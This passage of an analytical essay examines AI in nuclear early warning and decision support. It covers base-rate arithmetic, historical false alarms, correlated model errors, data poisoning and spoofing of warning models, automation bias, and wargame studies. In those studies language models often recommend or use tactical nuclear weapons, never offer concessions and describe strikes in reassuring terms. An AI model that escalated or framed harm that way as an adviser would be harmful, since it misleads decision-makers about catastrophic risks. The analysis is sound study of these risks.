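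The next step is a confidence judgement. The Defense Innovation Unit wants "confidence-scored alerts" displayed within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It wants them to work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or no human at all. Peck describes a tool for missile defence and does not connect it to the assessment that goes to the president. A similar score in nuclear warning would depend heavily on an assumption about how common attacks are, which it would not show.

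In the last step, AI could summarize the situation for the commander in a map and a few sentences, but these would not show which sensor's data conflicted with the rest or which harmless explanation the software had ruled out.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional sergeant in 2028 who used to check every warning against the sensor's settings and raw data. With new machine-learning tools, he can no longer access the raw data, and he has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alarm. Designers could choose to keep the data available, but he would not have time to study much of it.

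### What an alarm is worth

When an event is very rare, even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that specialists in computer intrusion detection still don't clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate means, two decades after a well-known paper warned them.

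The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

Over a million days (roughly 2,700 years), the sensor would raise about 100 false alarms and detect about one attack. The table includes a second, equally good sensor and counts only the days when both raise the alarm.

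| Illustrative case | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | About 1% |
| Two fully independent sensors agree | 0.98 | 0.01 | About 99% |
| Two agree, but 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms also appears on the second | 0.98 | 1 | About 50% |
| Two agree, but 1 in 10 also appears on the second | 0.98 | 10 | About 9% |

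The second sensor is valuable almost entirely because it is independent of the first. If it repeats just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, an alarm from both is no more likely to be real than false.

A false-alarm rate of one day in 10,000 is low by historical standards. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences that American officers held in 1979 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Four alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 led to threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior commanders.

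The chance of attack before any alarm is estimated from politics and intelligence, not from the sensors. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which was a good reason to doubt the report. In a crisis, political information can instead make an alarm more credible. If intelligence raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the sensor in the example is about 91 per cent likely to be real.

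A mistake in intelligence fusion can cause harm before any sensor raises an alarm. If a model misreads photographs of missile bases and reports preparations for war, the next false alarm will be far more believable.

### How two sensors come to share a mistake

A cloud that fools an infrared camera will not normally fool a radar, but software that interprets their data can undo part of that protection. Real launches are too rare to train a warning model well, so Falcone and colleagues expect developers to simulate launches using intelligence about adversaries' missiles. If developers train an infrared model and a radar model on simulations based on the same wrong estimate, a harmless rocket that resembles the simulated missile could set off both models.

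The available evidence that separately built models share mistakes comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

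*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But the figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three, so an event that surprised everyone would produce matching errors even among unrelated forecasters.

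Neither group tested infrared or radar software. Their results are a reason not to assume that models from different companies are independent, but they don't show what share of false alarms two warning models would have in common. The last two rows of the table depend entirely on that share.

### What people doubted in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow moved into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that story, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion.

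Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers had reviewed the raw data from the warning satellites and checked with the radars, and neither showed an attack. Those satellites belonged to the Defense Support Program. The Space Force has retired the program's last two satellites as it prepares to field a new warning architecture, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

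On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. A failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts was putting 2s where zeros belonged. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

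Although every command post was convinced that the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to close the matter. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off as part of the routine response to that conference, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

People have drawn opposite lessons from 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the overall system had worked, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data, and that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan adds that officials might have been jumpier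 if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The base-rate arithmetic supports Sagan, because officials would have more reason to believe the same display during a crisis.

On the night of 26 September 1983, during a tense period, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked the system's warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile field in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensor. Petrov decided that five missiles were too few for a real American attack, which he expected to be massive. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. Several levels of command stood above him, so he was not the only barrier to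 a Soviet response.

None of these systems used machine learning, so the alarms aren't evidence that AI would do worse. In 1980 it might have done better, since software that compared outgoing messages with the original data would have caught the stray digits, and NORAD installed such checks afterwards. In 1979 a learned classifier might well have been fooled, because developers would train it largely on simulated attacks and the screens were showing one. In 1983 a model trained without examples of that reflection could have repeated the satellites' mistake, though one that also considered the lack of radar detections might have corrected it.

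The history better supports the narrower claim that officers need evidence that has not passed through the part of the system that failed. In 1979 and 1980 they could bypass the processed display and check the sensor data directly. After the 1980 alarms, the Air Force told the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to compare NORAD's version with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. An officer who has only a fused display cannot make that comparison.

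Because no real attack ever came, the history also provides no evidence of how often sceptical officers would dismiss a true warning. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would have been wrong if an enemy had begun a real attack with five.

### Missing data and hostile data

Developers of an attack classifier can collect any number of cloud reflections and a fair number of test launches, but no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. They can use simulated attacks instead, but this makes the model's confidence score less reliable. If, again for illustration, half the training examples are attacks and the model has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the sensor above, an alarm will be correct 99.99 per cent of the time in the training data, but only 1 per cent of the time in a world with one attack in a million days. Engineers can adjust the score for the rarity of attacks, but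 nobody knows how rare attacks are.

A long record of correct answers is also weak evidence that a warning system is reliable. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right about nuclear missiles every day so far. Falcone and colleagues warn that a long run of correct readings can convince officers that a system is more accurate than it is, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement.

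They also worry that a model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify an unfamiliar input, such as a new North Korean missile. Unfamiliar inputs can also be natural, like the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm.

An adversary could cause errors on purpose. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from, so that it later fails in a way that suits the attacker. Spoofing means feeding false signals to a working system. Falcone and colleagues expect that spoofing to hide real missiles would come from a major nuclear power. They think a smaller state or a terrorist group might fake missiles to start a war between others. They base their argument on how such systems work and describe no actual case of either in missile warning.

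To make two separate sensors register a false missile attack, an attacker must imitate both a rocket's heat and its radar track, at matching times and places. But if the models that interpret the sensors' data were trained on the same dataset, or if one program fuses their reports, the attacker may need to corrupt only that dataset or program.

Shanahan points to cheaper ways to disrupt the slower kind of warning. Adversaries could fabricate audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, or use language models to produce tailored disinformation that distorts the signs analysts use to judge whether an attack is coming.

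### Fused pictures and false confidence

Shanahan's main warning in his 2025 article is that such errors may combine, and that AI across and beyond NC3 may create "false confidence in the information that is shaping leaders' situational awareness". When a flawed or manipulated model passes its error to other systems, they process it as ordinary data, and a minor mistake can have a disproportionate effect by the time it reaches a decision-maker.

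In a hypothetical example, an image-recognition program wrongly labels some trucks at a missile base as fuel carriers. A language model's summary of the week's reports then describes preparations for launch. A fusion program takes the summary into account and raises its rating of an ambiguous radar track. The commander sees three sources in agreement, but the first two depend on the same mislabelled photograph, which also influenced the third.

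Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, similarly says that AI systems are known for projecting confidence when they are wrong. Shanahan bases his case on plausible mechanisms, not measured error rates, and admits that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. He is "equally wary" of officers who dismiss a correct machine in favour of gut instinct, which he thinks could be just as calamitous.

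Research in China gives some support to this worry. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom describe studies by researchers affiliated with the Chinese military that combine measurements from several sensors into one judgment on whether an object is a ballistic missile. They argue that this can make it harder to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor. They conclude that China probably lacks a rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, though they concede that this is difficult to judge with high confidence. The conclusion is stronger than their evidence, since published studies show what researchers are interested in, not what the armed forces have built.

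### Whether AI would prevent more false alarms than it causes

Several specialists expect AI to make early warning safer. *Out of the Loop Again (2025)* argues that more accurate early warning would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and that AI suits the task because it can process large amounts of data quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future? (2019)* says that automated processing could help operators recognise false cues as the volume of data grows. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided people understand the risks better. An article in War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that offers compelling evidence that an alert is false, and so recommends restraint.

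Soviet engineers' response to the 1983 alarm partly supports this case. They improved the software to filter out such rare reflections, and over the years they built up a database of natural phenomena, which is what a learning system needs. But they also seem to have added a satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one view of the missile fields would always be free of glare. The GAO doubted that filtering could ever be complete, writing in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

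The illustrative figures show that the disagreement depends on how many false alarms the two sensors share. Suppose that AI cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100,000. If the sensors share one in a thousand of the remaining false alarms, an alarm from both is about 99 per cent likely to be real, the same as with the older, independent sensors. If they share fewer, the warning is more reliable than before. If they share one in ten, the figure drops to about 50 per cent, even though each sensor gives a tenth as many false alarms. A developer who reports only that a new model makes fewer mistakes therefore omits the most important number, which is the proportion of false alarms that the sensors share.

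Operating experience will not provide that number. A sensor would have to run for about 82 years without a false alarm before statisticians could be 95 per cent confident that it gives false alarms on fewer than one day in 10,000. In the example, two independent sensors would both give a false alarm on one day in 100 million, and confirming that rate in the same way would take about 820,000 years.

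Engineers would have to test for shared failures. They could replay years of recorded data through both models and count the false alarms that coincide. They could also corrupt one sensor's data and see whether the other's rating changes, or try the models on missile types left out of training. Trials with officers would be just as important. Some officers would see only the fused picture, while others would also see the separate sensor reports, and both groups would face a mix of false alarms and simulated attacks. If officers with AI caught more of the false alarms without dismissing more of the attacks, the optimists would have a strong case. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published such results.

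The system's design would also be evidence. Richter and Tom suggest looking for separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and for signs that fused output only advises the people who make the assessment. A state that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm might not want either safeguard if it slowed the warning. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks.

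### Which pledges reach the warning stage

Pledges that cover "informing" the decision, like the P3's, reach warning and fusion, and the narrow Biden–Xi sentence does not.

By contrast, the UN General Assembly's December resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" themselves, whether or not they use AI. Under the American definition of NC3, those systems include the sensors. The resolution's reasons include flawed outputs and distorted "decision-making environments", so it was evidently meant to cover more than the launch order. It is not binding, and it attributes the broad wording to France and Britain without mentioning that the United States had joined them.

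None of these texts requires a state to keep its sensors' reports separate or to let an officer see them.

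## Decision support and the leader's choice

After officers check a warning and find it sound, the leader still has to choose a response, usually from a short list that other people drew up. Decision support is software that summarises a situation or generates, ranks or recommends options for a person. It can influence the choice without making it. Kimball fears that lists devised by algorithms would leave out creative solutions a person might have thought of.

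Two former American officials think AI should be used in decision support. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said AI could show a president which targets no longer mattered and which had already been destroyed by other weapons. He doubted people could keep track of this during a nuclear war. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, said AI had to be "throughout our NC3 complex", as long as the president made the decision to use nuclear weapons.

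### An invented briefing

In this invented crisis, two nuclear-armed neighbours are at war. One has destroyed an air base with conventional missiles and moved its mobile nuclear launchers into a forest. The other country's leader wants options within two hours, and the defence staff use a program to draft them.

A staff officer first types in the objective, which is to stop the enemy from using the launchers. The leader never sees this wording. The program generates 40 courses of action, and most are attacks on the launchers because that is how the officer described the problem. If the officer had asked for ways to end the war without nuclear use, the list would have contained more ceasefire offers.

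Forty options are too many for a briefing, so the decision-support program drops any that would leave more than half of the enemy's launchers intact. This rule removes every option that does not involve an attack, including a telephone call to the enemy's leader.

For each remaining option, the program predicts what share of the launchers that option would destroy and how likely the enemy would then be to use nuclear weapons. The leader's slide shows both predictions as percentages. Engineers can test the first against weapons trials, but they have almost nothing to test the second against, because no country has ever used nuclear weapons on an enemy that could retaliate with its own.

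The program then ranks the options by a score:

score = share of launchers destroyed − (weight × chance that the enemy uses nuclear weapons)

With a weight of 1, an enemy nuclear attack that is certain to happen counts against an option as much as destroying every launcher counts for it. The table shows the scores for three weights. It includes the telephone call for comparison, although the program had dropped that option.

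| Option | Launchers destroyed | Chance that the enemy uses nuclear weapons | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 4 | Score, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and telephone | 0% | 10% | −0.1 | −0.4 | **−0.8** |
| Conventional strike | 60% | 20% | 0.4 | **−0.2** | −1.0 |
| Limited nuclear strike | 90% | 30% | **0.6** | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The predictions are the same for every weight, but each weight ranks a different option first. Choosing the weight means deciding how much risk of nuclear war is acceptable, which is a political judgement. The year before this crisis, a contractor set the weight to 1 during a software update.

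The slide therefore shows the limited nuclear strike at the top, marked as recommended, with the conventional strike below it. The staff have made the first option the default to save time, so crews are already preparing it and will continue unless the leader picks something else. The leader asks whether the figures are reliable. A general replies that the program did well in exercises, and the leader approves the nuclear strike. A human made the decision, so the state has kept a pledge like the Biden–Xi sentence.

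A leader may also approve more than they realise. Vaddi imagined a future president approving "option 1A" when autonomous weapons are already in the region. The weapons would then find and hit their own targets without separate approval for each strike. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system works this way today.

Human planners also steer a leader's choice when they frame objectives badly, discard awkward options or list their favourite first. But a leader can ask planners what they left out, and a planner who disagreed with the others may speak up. With a program, the leader can check what was left out only if the designers have kept the list of 40 options and the reason for each deletion. If they have, the leader might get a fuller record than a hurried human staff could supply.

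### Do people defer to the machine?

The leader in the briefing trusted the figures too readily. Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, but rarely in military settings.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each respondent had seven or ten seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten pictures as their own side's or the enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

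Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the probability of a change varied with the respondent's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

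That conclusion goes a little beyond what the study measured. Respondents who switched from a wrong answer to a right one also counted as switching, so the curve shows how much people relied on the advice, not how much of that reliance was a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence on accuracy, which is that among respondents who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice.

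Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. This time they counted mistakes directly, using the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group when they included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

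Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and AI was much more familiar by then.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. If it were right, distrust would be a far bigger problem than deference. The cadets faced 1,180 easier rounds in total, and an algorithm advised in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which suggests that about 519 easier rounds included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer in those rounds would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

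Distrusting a computer system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

The two experiments show that some people will abandon a correct judgement because a machine disagrees, even when they could have checked. They are much weaker evidence of how often a head of government would do so. The participants were survey respondents, not commanders, and the task involved no advisers, no consequences and only two possible answers. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a military would field a program only if it was usually right. That greater accuracy could increase automation bias, because a review of earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues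 found more of it with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. Neither measured how common errors of omission are, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. The leader who never thought of telephoning the enemy made an error of omission.

### Language models in wargames

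If a language model drafts or ranks the leader's options, its own tendencies also matter. Researchers have tested these tendencies by having models imitate experts, play national leaders or advise them.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, the newer models were less like the experts.

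Some differences were worrying. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing every team member as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what any of the models did. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". A leader who read such a discussion might think several people had examined the options, when one model had written every part.

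The game had no nuclear options (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026), so it cannot show how readily models turn to nuclear weapons. In another 2024 experiment, by Rivera and colleagues, models played invented nations. Jensen and colleagues report that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

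Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much less common. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes escalated a player's move at random to represent accidents.

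News coverage made the result sound more extreme. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, repeats the claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". In Payne's summary of results, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and an alert or a show of force counted as a signal.

Payne also found that the models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Listing a peaceful option on a leader's menu is therefore not enough if the program that ranks the options always puts it last. GPT-5.2 also described a plan for several tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". If a program writes the descriptions as well as the options, the leader may see only the reassuring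 description.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, whose other features may explain part of the difference. An evaluation without a deadline could still have made the model look safe.

But Payne's models were players trying to win, not advisers, and no human could overrule them. Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing decision support by asking eight models to recommend a course of action to a state. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question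 five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because the two studies count different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gave each model many chances to use a weapon. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The number of turns explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from the role, the scenarios or the particular models, but the studies cannot separate these effects.

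Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem for a staff than the average answer. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. Two officers who each ran the program once on the same question in the invented crisis could therefore give the leader different advice, one recommending a nuclear threat and the other a conventional one.

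The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They made no significant difference for the other five models.

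Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In those 14 answers, the models proposed cooperation with conditions, whereas the original menu had offered only cooperation or refusal. In most cases, reviewers could match the models' alternatives to a listed option. Still, the result shows that a fixed menu can leave out a compromise that the model would have chosen over the listed options.

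*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a seemingly trivial setting can matter. Nine models advised a fictional state whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win, so launching was always the best move under the game's rules. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended launching nearly every time.

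Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to recommend a launch. When its side was already winning, it did so in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent, while telling it to analyse the same English prompt in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent. Each figure comes from 30 runs. The game is too artificial to predict advice in a real crisis, but few leaders would think to ask what language their software had reasoned in.

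The three studies from 2026 extend the experiment by Rivera and colleagues but don't replicate it. Developers have released newer models than any of those tested, so the exact percentages are likely to go out of date quickly. The sensitivity to deadlines, wording and repetition has appeared across several generations of models, and a military would need to test for it in whichever system it bought. Jensen and colleagues had no human baseline, so their results don't show that human advisers would be steadier. None of the simulations tested whether a real leader would follow the models' advice.

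### Lin's costs and benefits

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers a way to decide where such software belongs. Lin puts the launch decision at one extreme, where he thinks using AI is absurd, and a word processor's auto-complete at the other, where nobody objects. Most serious proposals lie in between, and he offers five principles for judging them:

1. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control.
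2. Nobody can judge the risks of AI apart from a country's forces and doctrine.
3. States are unlikely to agree on limits, because they could not verify them.
4. Each state can reduce the risks of its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

In an example of the fifth, AI could flag signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, and a human would review them.

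Under the fourth principle, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Two matter especially for menus: people can check the output against a clear ground truth, and the rest of the system can work without the AI. Lin therefore thinks AI is better suited to optimisation than to recommending courses of action, which requires judging things like an enemy's intentions. In the invented crisis, he would presumably worry less about a program that plotted the missiles' flight paths than about one that recommended firing them. He would also prefer AI that helps select targets in peacetime, when planners have time to review its work, to AI that selects them during a war.

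The distinction is useful but easy to evade. The program in the briefing was an optimiser, since it searched for the option with the highest score. It became a decision aid for nuclear war because someone had put the risk of nuclear war into the formula. A government that adopted Lin's test would need to check what the score includes, not just what the manufacturer calls the product.

Lin says that the six conditions measure different things and cannot be traded off against one another, but also that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. Simply counting them could mislead, because a menu program might have commercial equivalents, be easy to switch off and leave time for review, yet have no ground truth for its most important prediction. For a decision about nuclear use, that one failure should probably outweigh the conditions the program meets.

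### Will politics keep the decision human?

A commentary in AI Frontiers gives reasons to worry less about AI's influence on the leader's choice. According to the commentary, using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision, and political leaders are too sure of their own judgement to let a machine decide or to "blindly follow its advice". A democratic leader who proposed doing so would lose office, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The commentary's other reason is that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear targeting, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, unlike the thousands of moving targets in the war with Iran.

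This argument is persuasive about delegation, because no leader seems to have wanted the delegation that the pledges forbid. McGuire recalled that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would use it that way.

The evidence about military need is weaker. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But China would be unlikely to publish requests for its most secret programmes. Some nuclear targets also move. Vaddi gave the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest. With out-of-date information, the United States might need several weapons to destroy it.

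The main problem with arguing that AI advice matters little because leaders will decide is that AI can shape the choices put to them. The leader in the briefing used their own judgement, but on two options that a program had selected and four percentages that it had predicted. A confident leader is no better protected against this than a timid one, since neither knows what was left out. This can happen even if the leader never consults an AI, because staff can do so before the meeting. AI already generates options for the commander of STRATCOM, although the confirmed uses concern logistics.

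The AI Frontiers commentary contains evidence for the critics' case. It notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis were raised in the first days and discarded after longer discussion. If software writes the first list of options, it will have the most influence in that early period. The commentary also accepts that AI could make humans more likely to choose nuclear war, through deception, misperception and shorter decision times. It mainly takes issue with the idea of machines that launch weapons by themselves, while Kimball worries mainly about badly informed people, so their positions are closer than the commentary's title suggests.

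Politics offers some protection when a crisis moves slowly, because a leader with days to decide can hear from diplomats, allies and rival advisers, reject all the options presented and ask for others. Much of that protection disappears if the leader has only one slide and a few minutes.

### What control would require

For a leader to control the decision rather than just approve it, a reasonable minimum would be enough time to ask why the staff dropped an option and to hear the answer. In the hypothetical crisis, two hours would have been plenty, but the staff spent nearly all of that time preparing the slide.

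The leader also needs to understand the menu of options, but can do so without understanding the model. Three sentences could explain the objective, the rule for dropping options and the weight on nuclear risk. If a modest change in the weight reverses the ranking, the slide should show that. The staff should also run the program several times and report how often the recommendation changed.

Someone has to bring the leader information that did not come through the same software. If every step from the sensors to the recommendation is automated, as in one of Lin's examples, the leader has nothing to compare the recommendation with. A second model is a poor substitute for a separate source, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A small team of planners who work from the original reports and have not seen the program's list would be better, even if they were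 slower and produced only one or two alternatives.

Finally, the leader must be able to refuse. The slide should list holding fire as an option and describe its likely consequences as fully as those of a strike, and crews should not prepare an attack by default while the leader is deciding. Advisers must be willing to say when the program is wrong. A government could test this in exercises by planting a bad recommendation without warning the participants and recording whether anyone rejects it.

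## Short warning times and retaliation authorised in advance

A president who wanted to fire American land-based missiles before an incoming strike reached them would have minutes, whereas the leader in the invented crisis had two hours. Launching nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming strike but before it has destroyed them is called launch under attack. Many writers call it launch on warning, and according to the National Security Archive (2019), the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War.

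The deadline exists mainly because of the missiles in silos. According to a lecture published by Princeton University (2023), the Pentagon expected in the late 1970s that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to destroy a significant share of the silos in a surprise attack, so it prepared the silo missiles for launch on warning. Submarines on patrol are hidden and bombers can take off, but silos can't move. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Things to Know Before Watching A House of Dynamite* calls the resulting pressure to launch "use-it-or-lose-it". A president willing to lose the silo missiles could wait, as long as orders could still reach the submarines.

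### The time budget

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) gives times for the steps that follow the president's choice. Blair, a former launch officer for silo-based Minuteman missiles, became a persistent critic of prompt launch.

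Estimates of the time available for the decision itself vary widely. An issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts it at 12 minutes at most, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* puts it at two or three minutes at best.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight from Russia | About 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Missile flight from a nearby submarine | About 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
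| Briefing on the options | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| President's decision | At most 12 minutes | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| | Less than 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| | 6 minutes or less in some situations | Blair |
| | 2–3 minutes at best | Lewis |
| Authentication | A few seconds | Blair |
| Preparing and sending the order | About 2 minutes | Blair |
| Silo crews' checklist | A little over 1 minute | Blair |
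| All silo missiles launched | Less than 5 minutes after the order | Blair |

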